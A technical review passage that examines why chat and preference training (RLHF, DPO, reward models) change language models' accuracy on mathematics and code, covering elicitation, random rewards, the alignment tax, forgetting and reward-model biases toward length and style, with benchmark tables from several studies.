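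In the 4B model, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with the same mathematics prompts and 12.7 with web questions. A reward model can improve judged quality only to the extent that good answers to the prompts differ in more than the final result, and good answers to competition problems differ little in other ways.

These results all come from single-turn answers with a fixed token limit, written by models without the long "thinking" phase that current models use on hard problems. An AIME score of 12 or 14 is also very low by current standards. A strong reasoning model may not respond in the same way.

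### Chat training in models that already reason

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger models in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on millions of reasoning samples, mostly from versions of DeepSeek R1, and then ran several stages of reinforcement learning, beginning with RLHF. The reward model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. For the RLHF stage, they reused some of the prompts from those pairs but removed the ones about mathematics and competitive programming. They describe the resulting set as free of mathematics and code, but one source of the pairs covers code, so a few ordinary programming questions may have remained.

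The reward model saw only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. Training cut responses off at 12,000 tokens, and an unfinished response went to the reward model as it stood, which usually earned it a low score. The stage took about 800 steps and had these effects on the two dedicated thinking models:

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
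| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.6 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software bugs) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 38.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| GPQA | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| IFBench (less familiar instructions than IFEval) | 23.2 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

The gain of about ten points on LiveCodeBench is the most striking result in this literature. The models had already learned from more than two million samples of code reasoning, so learning how to present a program is a much less likely explanation for their gain than for the gains in Yin and colleagues' base models. The gains in math are smaller, and the 14B model's gain of 0.7 points on AIME 2025 could be noise.

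Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to less verbosity and repetition, which leave more of the token budget for useful reasoning. They give two reasons for the loss on IFEval. The training prompts resemble IFEval's prompts in meaning, and the reward model favors qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. The resemblance could explain why the effect is so large, but only the conflict explains why it is negative. (A later stage with an instruction verifier repaired the loss.)

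NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) described a similar pattern in a 49-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.3. Two rounds of preference optimization on general chat prompts raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1, and its scores on every other benchmark in the evaluation except IFEval also improved. NVIDIA speculates that RLHF helps the model make better use of knowledge and skills it already has.

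This case is weaker evidence than *Nemotron-Cascade*. The detailed scores are for the fine-tuned model and the finished one, so the differences between them also include the effect of a separate round of instruction training. Between those two models, the MATH500 score rose from 93.2 to 96.6 with reasoning on but fell from 76.8 to 74.0 with it off. NVIDIA also chose checkpoints partly by their scores on reasoning benchmarks, which somewhat inflates later scores.

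### Twenty-four runs with and without thinking

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) report the largest set of matched runs in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They started with base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They briefly fine-tuned two copies of each of these four models on about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with a written plan before each answer and one without. They then trained all eight copies on about 7,500 real chat requests with a reward model, using three different algorithms, for a total of 24 runs.

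MATH500 accuracy rose in all 24 cases, by between 0.4 and 21.8 points, whereas earlier work on preference optimization had found large losses on this test. Some of the gain only recovered accuracy that the models had lost earlier. The largest gain was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without thinking, which went from 28.8 to 50.6, but the model had scored 45.2 before the Gemini examples lowered its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally scored 74.6, and none of its six trained versions scored above 66.

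IFEval scores fell in 18 of the runs. The thinking version of the Llama base model dropped from 56.0 to 36.4 with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the losses to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether an answer obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas", but that can't be the whole explanation. If the reward did not depend on such constraints, its covariance with obedience would be about zero, and training would not change obedience. A loss of almost twenty points suggests that the reward favored answers that break the rules, or at least habits that lead to breaking them. This supports Wang and colleagues' account of a conflict.

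### Skill that the model already has

NVIDIA speculates, in a version of the elicitation hypothesis, that pretraining has already given the model the skill and chat training only makes the model use it more reliably. If so, accuracy should rise quickly and then level off, and it should rise less in models that already use the skill reliably. Training should also do little for problems that the starting model almost never solves.

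The first prediction holds in Yin and colleagues' runs with different amounts of data. Training on about 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4 and HumanEval from 58.5 to 83.5. With 5,000 prompts, the scores were 79.2 and 82.3. Judged quality kept improving after accuracy had nearly stopped, with AlpacaEval rising from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. The larger sets also got more rounds of training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from that of computing time.

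Bhaskar and colleagues' results are a good test of whether models gain less from chat training if they already work through problems before answering. Under GRPO, the four models without thinking gained an average of 10.9 points on MATH500, while the four with thinking gained 2.3. In three of the four pairs, the final scores of the thinking and non-thinking versions were within about a point of each other. A natural reading is that chat training taught the non-thinking models to work through a problem, which the thinking models had already learned from their fine-tuning examples.

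They also trained the Llama base model on mathematics with a verifier, which puts these gains in proportion:

| Version | Before | After chat training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 13.0 | 18.8 | 21.5 |
| With thinking | 18.8 | 19.4 | 24.7 |

Chat training achieved about two thirds of the gain from mathematics training when the model answered without thinking, but only a tenth when it answered with thinking. Chat and mathematics training may therefore have been nearly equal in Yin and colleagues' experiment because the base models they started from answered without a thinking phase. Mathematics training slightly lowered both versions' AlpacaEval chat scores, from 26.8 to 25.3 and from 29.7 to 28.5.

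It is less clear whether chat training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yin and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 90 AIME problems. On a single attempt, the 4B base model was right 7.7% of the time and its chat-trained copy 11.7%. In 32 attempts, the base model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once and the chat-trained copy 36.7%, a difference of three problems. The relative advantage shrinks from about a half to a tenth, as one would expect if training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The small gain at 32 attempts doesn't show that the model acquired a new ability either. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 10% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts rises from 48% to 97%, even though the model could already solve it before training.

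When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its MATH500 score dropped to 46.2. This helps rule out the chat material itself as the cause of the gains. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so it keeps using its own ways of solving problems, whereas fine-tuning pushes it toward someone else's answers.

Any gain can be explained afterward as the elicitation of hidden skill. A stricter test would measure that skill beforehand and use it to predict the gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary accuracy can't serve as that measure. It compares two checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from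 one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

### Reasoning that fits the token budget

If chat training helps by removing verbosity and repetition, as Wang and colleagues propose, fewer answers should reach the token limit, and the gain should shrink when the limit is higher. Answers that were already well within the limit should not improve.

Their training setup did encourage this. A response that hadn't finished after 12,000 tokens usually got a low reward, and they observed that the models spent fewer tokens on simple questions after the stage. But the limit in the tests was 64,000 tokens. If the stage only helped the 8B model finish its answers, a gain of 10.7 points on LiveCodeBench would mean that at least 10.7% of its answers were unfinished before the stage, or about 15% if the newly finished answers were correct as often as the others. That is a high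 share for a model that had learned from reasoning samples of at most 32,000 tokens, unless it often got stuck in loops. Counting the unfinished answers before and after the stage would settle the question, as would a control run that rewarded the model only for finishing.

Yin and colleagues' base model often gave very long answers, possibly because it got stuck in loops. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of its answers reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 1.4% after chat training. On MATH500, the median answer length changed little, from 466 tokens in the base model to between 433 and 557 after reinforcement learning. Shorter reasoning in general therefore can't explain the gain, though having fewer answers that reach the limit might explain part of it.

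More economical use of tokens is a plausible cause of the gains in long-reasoning models, especially under a training limit like Wang and colleagues', but it is not a general one. It fits Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment poorly. There, chat training made the Llama base model's answers to chat requests about 170 words longer, with or without thinking, yet accuracy in mathematics rose.

### A reward model that recognizes correct answers

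Perhaps the reward model is fairly good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because its training data contain many comparisons in which the preferred answer is also the more accurate one. If so, training with it should work nearly as well as training with a verifier on problems with definite answers, and removing those problems from training should remove most of the gain. More accurate reward models should also produce more accurate policies.

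Training the 4B model with Yin and colleagues' reward model raised its MATH500 score by 7.2 points, while training it with the verifier on the same mathematics problems, in the same order, raised it by 8.2. The gain from the reward model is consistent with it recognizing correct solutions without an answer key, but also with the 4B model needing no information about correctness to improve.

*Nemotron-Cascade* is evidence against a simple version of this account, because accuracy rose after Wang and colleagues had removed the mathematics and competitive programming prompts. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, the AIME 2025 score dropped by about 2%. Their reward model picks the better answer in 98.4% of the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But mistakes by a policy that solves most AIME problems are presumably much harder to spot than the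 wrong answers in that test, so a reward model may improve a weak policy's mathematics but make a strong policy's worse.

Comparisons between reward models don't show a clear benefit from a better judge either. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat run with smaller reward models from the same family, and the MATH500 scores were 78.6 with 3 billion parameters, 80.0 with 4 billion and 79.2 with 8 billion. Bhaskar and colleagues' results on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, don't support their conclusion that a strong reward model preserves performance outside chat while a weak one harms it. The thinking version of the Llama base model started at 61.1 and ended at 47.7 with the strongest of three reward models, 61.7 with the middle one and 54.6 with the weakest.

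These objections don't rule out a broader version of the account. The reward model may give higher scores to careful, consistent, step-by-step answers to requests of every kind, and the language model may carry that habit over to mathematics. But this version is hard to distinguish from elicitation, because the chat reward would be drawing out a way of working that the model already has.

### Would almost any reward do?

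Some models improve even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A gain of 7.6 points in another Qwen model is therefore not by itself evidence that a chat reward contains anything useful for mathematics.

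The result is puzzling because a random reward has zero covariance with correctness, so by the basic calculation its average effect on accuracy should start at zero. Any systematic gain must come from something the calculation omits. One candidate is clipping, a rule in common training algorithms that limits how much the probability of each token in an answer can change in one round. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Random updates could therefore favor what the model already tends to do, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes an effective habit of reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and finds the bias from clipping too small to act as a useful signal.

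Clipping can't explain the gains in *Nemotron-Cascade*. It limits the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities, but Wang and colleagues updated the model only once on each batch of samples, so that ratio was always exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

Memorization is another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards had small and unstable effects. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorized test problems in Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family as Yin and colleagues' main models.

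Their results on AIME 2026 are less vulnerable to this problem because the competition took place after Qwen3 was released. The chat-trained 4B model also beat the base model on this exam when given one or a few attempts per question. The exam has only thirty questions, so it can provide evidence of a gain but not an estimate of its size.

Memorization doesn't explain every random-reward result either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved, while ordinary base Llama models got worse. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model benefited from uninformative rewards on only two kinds of task. Mao and colleagues found that OLMo-2 improved on freshly generated problems, but only in checkpoints from late in its training, when it was learning from selected, task-focused data.

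In their experiment most relevant to chat training, they replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and rewarded the answers at random. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. Random rewards apparently help only when the prompt makes the model do something resembling mathematics. Few chat requests do, so random rewards on chat prompts should have little effect.

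Gains from random rewards also vary widely between runs. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint sixteen times on the same set of answers, drawing new random rewards for each run. The checkpoint started at 13.5%, and the best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. With a different set of answers, the average gain was 13.7 points. A random reward pushes training in a random direction, which is sometimes a good one. Comparing the luckiest of these runs with an ordinary run on a chat reward would be misleading.

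Still, Yin and colleagues' own results are consistent with almost any reward being enough. All eight of their main runs on the 4B model, covering every combination of prompts and rewards, ended between 77.6 and 81.0 on MATH500, and they had no run with random rewards on the same chat prompts to rule this out. The Llama results are harder to explain this way. All twelve of Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama runs improved on MATH500, although Llama base models usually get worse under random rewards. However, the models in those runs had first learned from Gemini's answers, and the Llama model that did gain from random rewards had also learned from a stronger model.

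## Losses from forgetting and competing objectives

Researchers have long asked whether preference training damages a model's other abilities, and they call such a loss an alignment tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give an exact definition for training that teaches reasoning models to recognize and refuse harmful requests, and it carries over to any preference stage. With C(π) again the share of a test's questions that a policy answers correctly,

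tax = max(0, C(policy before the stage) − C(policy after the stage)).

The tax is zero whenever a stage raises accuracy, so averaging it over many benchmarks can show a loss where there is none. If a stage has no real effect and the noise in each measured difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average tax is about 0.6 points, because chance gains count as zero and so don't offset chance losses. The signed change, or spillover, doesn't have this bias.

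### Forgetting, conflict and changed form

These losses have different causes. In forgetting, training no longer rewards a skill, and changes to the shared parameters can damage it as a side effect. For example, a chat stage without translation prompts does not reward good translation, so the model can get worse at it. In a conflict, the judge prefers an incorrect answer, so training works directly against correctness. A change in form lowers the measured score with little or no loss of ability. The model can still do the task, but it refuses, stops early, or puts the result where the scoring program doesn't find it.

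A developer who has the checkpoints from before and after training, and the judge that supplied the preferences, can largely tell whether accuracy fell because of changed answer form, conflicting objectives or forgetting. They first rescore the new model's answers with a program that accepts any reasonable form, then rerun the failed questions with a higher token limit and explicit format instructions. Any accuracy this recovers was lost to changed form. For the questions that are still wrong, they have the judge compare correct answers from the old checkpoint with wrong answers from the new one. If the judge prefers the wrong answers, reward and correctness have a negative covariance on those questions, and the cause is conflict. Otherwise, forgetting is more likely.

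After DPO, the policy's implied reward can't replace the judge in the test, because that reward is high for whatever training made more likely, right or wrong. The test can also misclassify a habit that spreads from one task to another. If judges prefer chat answers that skip intermediate steps, the model may start skipping them in mathematics, where the same judges would have preferred the correct answer. The resulting errors would be classified as forgetting, although the habit came from the judges' preferences in chat.

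Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, separated errors of form from errors of content in Qwen3.5-4B. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to handle questions about company filings. It was then trained with DPO on 549 preference pairs, most of which favored a long analytical answer over a shortened one without its figures and dates. An extra term in the loss kept the preferred answers likely. Over eight training runs, average accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0% at extracting three fields from a passage, from 98.8% to 95.2% at writing tool calls, and from 93.8% to 63.6% at sorting queries into five categories.

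About halfway through training, a strict scorer would have shown extraction falling to 61.6%, because the model had begun writing section numbers differently, such as "1" for "Item 1". A scorer that accepted both forms gave 98.8%. In the sorting task, however, most of the loss was real. At the end of training, 10.6% of answers did not begin with a valid category, typically because the model had made one up, and 25.8% named a valid category that was wrong. Format errors therefore account for at most 10.6 of the 30 points lost.

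The rest looks like forgetting. The fine-tuning data included the sorting task but the preference data did not, so no pair favored a wrong category. Extraction was also missing from the preference data, yet the model could still do it. Yuan suggests that sorting suffered most because a bare label is so unlike the long answers that the pairs favored, but three tasks are too few to establish this. The training adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters, so the number of parameters trained is a poor guide to the damage.

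### From prompts to weight averaging

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports an early measurement of the alignment tax that used a prompt instead of preference training. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, and was meant to make language models act as helpful assistants. The researchers tested it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It lowered the small models' scores on language and coding tests and left the large models' scores about the same. This loss can't be forgetting, because the prompt did not change the weights. Askell and colleagues suppose that the prompt confused the small models.

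Preference training itself caused losses in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, after RLHF, performance fell below GPT-3's on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. OpenAI responded with a form of replay, which means continuing to train on old material. It mixed in updates that raise the likelihood of pretraining text, adding the term γ · E[log π(text)] to the usual RLHF objective, where the average is over pretraining text and γ sets the term's weight. This greatly reduced the losses without lowering human labelers' scores. The result is consistent with forgetting, since the model could recover the old skills and keep the new behavior. It doesn't rule out a conflict between the objectives on the tests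 themselves, because the labelers were rating other tasks.

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. Average accuracy over seven language tests fell for the small models. For those with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it rose when the prompt contained only the question and stayed level when the prompt also contained worked examples. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning what an answer should look like, which worked examples already show a raw language model. RLHF on ordinary conversation also raised the HumanEval scores of models already trained on Python code, which Bai and colleagues attributed to better instruction following.

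By 2023, researchers were comparing remedies. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a pronounced tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, and the best trade-off between alignment and retained ability came from a very simple method, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

It also proposed varying α across layers and extended the findings to Mistral-7B. Averaging is useful if most of the preference gain comes early on the path between the two sets of weights and most of the loss comes late. For example, if the gain grows as 1 − (1 − α)² and the loss as α², the midpoint keeps three quarters of the gain with a quarter of the loss. If both grew in proportion to α, averaging would only undo part of the training.

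More recent methods intervene earlier. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) works on the choice of training pairs for DPO, and Sun and colleagues change the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the new objective and h the gradient of accuracy on reasoning tasks. When their inner product is negative, the method replaces g with

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h,

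which removes the part of the step that would lower accuracy. In the earlier two-parameter example, the quality gradient was (0.3, 0.2) and the gradient of the test that got worse was (0.1, −0.4). The corrected step is (0.33, 0.08). To first order it leaves the test score unchanged and keeps 89% of the gain in quality. The correction protects only skills whose gradients the developer computes, so it can't guard against a loss that nobody thought to measure.

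### The same preferences at different strengths

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, made it possible to vary the strength of preference training after it has finished. They inserted a copy of a model's bottom layer and trained only that copy, using DPO on UltraFeedback. For each new token, they then combined the model's scores (logits) for the possible tokens:

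λ · (scores with the trained layer) + (1 − λ) · (scores without it).

Setting λ = 0 gives the fine-tuned model without preference training, and λ = 1 gives the DPO-trained model. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever DPO changed. In the ideal solution, using λ is equivalent to training with β/λ instead of β, so λ = 2 corresponds to half the KL penalty. Combining scores token by token only approximates this equivalence. GSM8K, in the table, consists of grade-school math word problems.

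| λ | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 8.3 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 30.5 | 60.1 | 54.8 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 45.1 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 61.1 | 34.3 |

Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 82.2 to 65.5 at λ = 2, twice the strength that DPO actually reached. DPO itself (λ = 1) lowered the score by 9.5 points. Going from λ = 1.5 to λ = 2 lowered it by another 3.5 without improving Arena-Hard. TruthfulQA rose throughout, so the same change made the model worse at word problems and better at avoiding common misconceptions. Llama, with the same data and method, gained 3.6 points on GSM8K by λ = 1 and then fell below its starting score, which is the pattern of overoptimization.

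Zhu and colleagues give only one GSM8K score per setting and no breakdown of the errors, so part of Qwen's loss could come from a change in the form of its answers. They give more evidence about the cause of a loss on MT-Bench, where a judge scores two-turn conversations. Qwen's second-turn score fell from 7.0 to 6.7 at λ = 1 and 5.6 at λ = 2, while its first-turn score improved. UltraFeedback contains only single-turn requests, which suggests that training on it made Qwen forget some of its ability to handle a second turn. But in one example, a model solves a puzzle about parked cars and, when the user next asks for the car colors from last to first, lists colors that are popular with car buyers. It gives the right order when the request begins "According to the above passage", so in this case the model could still use the earlier turn when given a clearer cue.

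### Small losses in Qwen3

Losses can be much smaller in a full commercial training recipe. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) follows a 32-billion-parameter model through three stages. The first is reinforcement learning with verifiers on reasoning problems. The second is supervised fine-tuning that adds a mode in which the model answers without thinking. The third is "general RL" on more than twenty kinds of task.

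| Benchmark | Mode | After reasoning RL | After fine-tuning | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Thinking | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Thinking | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | Thinking | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | Thinking | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Thinking | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Non-thinking | – | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Non-thinking | – | 31.1 | 31.3 |
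| GPQA | Non-thinking | – | 50.4 | 54.6 |

The supervised stage accounted for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME, even though Qwen's developers had tried to prevent this by taking the thinking examples from the model's own earlier answers. General RL lowered the AIME score by another half point, which could be noise, and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.5 points.

The effects of General RL can't be attributed to preference training alone. Its rewards came from fixed rules, comparison with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences, and the table doesn't separate their effects. The fixed rules may explain why IFEval rose by 6.6 points here but fell by about 21 in the 8B Nemotron-Cascade model, whose chat stage used only a reward model.

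### SimPO's eleven-point deficit

A drop in accuracy that looks like an alignment tax can instead come from the choice of algorithm. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training each five times on the same data. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, reaching 38.2% on GSM8K, 11.5 points lower. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and does not compare the policy with its starting point.

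The untrained model scored 31.2%, so SimPO raised accuracy by seven points, and its deficit reflects a smaller gain. The experiment also provides little evidence about human taste, because the preference pairs came from a model's attempts at GSM8K training problems.

SimPO's settings may also have disadvantaged it. Its loss sets a target for the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, and Li's values (β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5) put that target at five nats per token. To meet it, the model would have to make the preferred answer's tokens about 150 times as likely, on a geometric average, as the rejected answer's. Two attempts at the same word problem share much of their wording, so it is hard to see how a model could approach this target without getting worse at ordinary mathematical text.

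Under strict matching, which requires the answer in a fixed format, SimPO scored highest at seven billion parameters, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 75.8% for the untrained model. Under flexible matching, DPO led SimPO by 85.0% to 81.0%. At three billion parameters, the choice of scorer reverses the sign of the effect. DPO raised strict accuracy from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered flexible accuracy from 62.9% to 42.9%. The untrained model rarely used the required format, so its strict score was already too low to show what looks like a large loss. Flexible matching also missed some of SimPO's correct answers at seven billion parameters, so part of the 20-point loss may come from a change in how the answers were written.

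### Does every preference stage cost capability?

According to a simple argument, every stage of preference training must make a model worse at some skill it learned earlier. Earlier training has made the model's weights as good as possible for that skill, and preference training then changes them for reasons unrelated to it. Any move away from the best weights makes the model worse at the skill.

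If accuracy is at a maximum, the conclusion nearly follows. The gradient of accuracy is zero there, so a small change δ in the parameters lowers accuracy by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H measures how sharply accuracy curves downward in each direction. Halving the change cuts the drop in accuracy to a quarter. A change in a direction where accuracy is flat does not lower it.

But models rarely start at a maximum for correctness, so chat training can still improve it. Chat training raised MATH500 scores in all 24 of Bhaskar and colleagues' runs and added ten points on LiveCodeBench in Nemotron-Cascade. Qwen3's two modes share the same weights, but general reinforcement learning (RL) affected them differently. It slightly lowered AIME and LiveCodeBench scores in thinking mode, which had just been through RL on mathematics and code. In non-thinking mode, which had not, it raised AIME by 2.5 points and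 GPQA by 4.2.

Preferences are also related to the skill in many cases, since judges often prefer the more accurate answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and then applied several preference methods. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, factual accuracy held up best after DPO and KTO (a related method that learns from single answers labeled good or bad) and worst after supervised fine-tuning alone. This is weaker evidence than an answer key would give, because a judge model did most of the scoring by comparing responses with reference answers, and it agreed with human annotators on only 78% of the factuality comparisons.

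A skill does not necessarily get worse when a model is trained on something else. Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on three general tests of science and common sense. The untrained model averaged 59.3%. After training on GSM8K with six different algorithms, the averages were between 59.0% and 59.5%, although GSM8K accuracy had risen by as much as 27 points. The weights evidently changed in directions that had little effect on the general tests. The training was short and used a low learning rate, so longer runs could do more damage.

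A defender of the argument could reply that all the gains come from unfinished training, and that a model already at its best in every skill would have to lose something. That is close to true by definition, and it implies that a preference stage puts a skill most at risk when the model has just finished heavy correctness training on that skill and is no longer rewarded for it.

### Which models lose

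The amount of training a skill has received seems to matter more than its score. In Yuan's experiment, extraction started at 97.5% and was retained, while the sorting task, which fine-tuning had taught, started lower and lost 30 points. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the model that was stronger on GSM8K lost accuracy and the weaker one gained, which fits either explanation. Neither experiment varied the amount of earlier training, so this is a conjecture.

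On-policy sampling, where the model trains on answers it has just written, should also help, since the model keeps its own ways of working. Yin and colleagues' reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts raised MATH500 scores in all three of their models, whereas DPO on ready-made UltraFeedback answers lowered the GSM8K score of Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model by 9.5 points. The starting models, tests and rewards differ too much for a fair comparison, and Zhu and colleagues' Llama model gained under DPO. In Li's more controlled setting, online reinforcement learning reached 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO reached 49.1%, but neither method lowered scores on the general tests. Li's result therefore favors on-policy training for learning a task but doesn't show whether it reduces forgetting.

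A KL penalty averages over answers to the training prompts, so it does not directly restrain the model's behavior on other prompts. The extra term in Yuan's loss had the same weakness. It kept the preferred answers about as likely as before, but performance on the sorting task still collapsed. Replay, by contrast, adds other material to training.

Stronger penalties do seem to reduce losses, but they also seem to reduce gains. At λ = 0.5, which corresponds to doubling β, Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model had 47% of DPO's loss on GSM8K and 60% of DPO's gain on Arena-Hard. Yuan also cites Pollanen (2026), who found that as β varied, a larger gap between preferred and rejected answers went with worse logical reasoning (a correlation of −0.91). But a penalty isn't always necessary, since Li's online runs had none and their general scores did not fall.

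Model size gave the clearest pattern in 2022, when Bai and colleagues compared models of one family and suggested that larger models forget less when they learn something new. Across families, size explains much less. InstructGPT's largest model was bigger than any of theirs and still lost accuracy, while Li's small models kept their general scores. Zhu and colleagues' two models are almost the same size, but one's GSM8K score rose and the other's fell. It is still risky to predict large models' results from small ones, as Bai and colleagues warned, because a loss at one size can be larger, smaller or even a gain at another.

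## What reward models respond to: substance, length and format

The outcome of preference training also depends on which features of an answer raise its reward. A reward model can rank answers well and still train a language model to add features such as length and lists without improving its answers, because these features usually accompany good answers in the reward model's training data.

Suppose a reward model's score is w₁ · substance + w₂ · length, and in every training pair the better answer exceeds the worse one by the same amount d in both substance and length. Their scores then differ by (w₁ + w₂) · d, so the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A model that scores only substance and a model that only counts words can fit the data equally well, and both rank every new pair of this kind correctly. Their scores diverge when a policy trained against them writes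 long answers without the substance, because each unit of padding adds w₂ to the score.

Real preference data contain some pairs in which the shorter answer wins, so they carry information about the separate weights. How much information they carry depends on how developers build the pairs. If a strong model writes all the preferred answers and a weak one writes all the rejected ones, every stylistic habit of the strong model becomes a sign of quality. In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues added pairs that work against this. They had the stronger of two models answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, then labeled its answer as rejected and the weaker model's answer to the real prompt as preferred.

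Length is the best-studied of these features, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, and measures the share of an answer's words that repeat the question.

### Wrong answers in a better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much style affects the judgments of nearly 40 reward models by giving them wrong answers in a more attractive style than the correct ones. For the chat, mathematics and code questions, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so neither had the style of a stronger model. Each answer came in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. In the "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate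 style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best average but did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. It picked the correct answer in only 28.4% of those in mathematics and 30.7% of those in code. Converting its three overall accuracies to log-odds gives about 2.1, 1.1 and −0.1. By this rough measure, a more elaborate style influenced its choices as much as correctness did. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the correct answer was the plainer one.

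In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct sentence has a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the longer one. The scores barely reflected whether the physics was right, so a small preference for length was enough to decide the comparison.

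Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on the safety questions. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so a score labeled "correctness" doesn't necessarily measure it.

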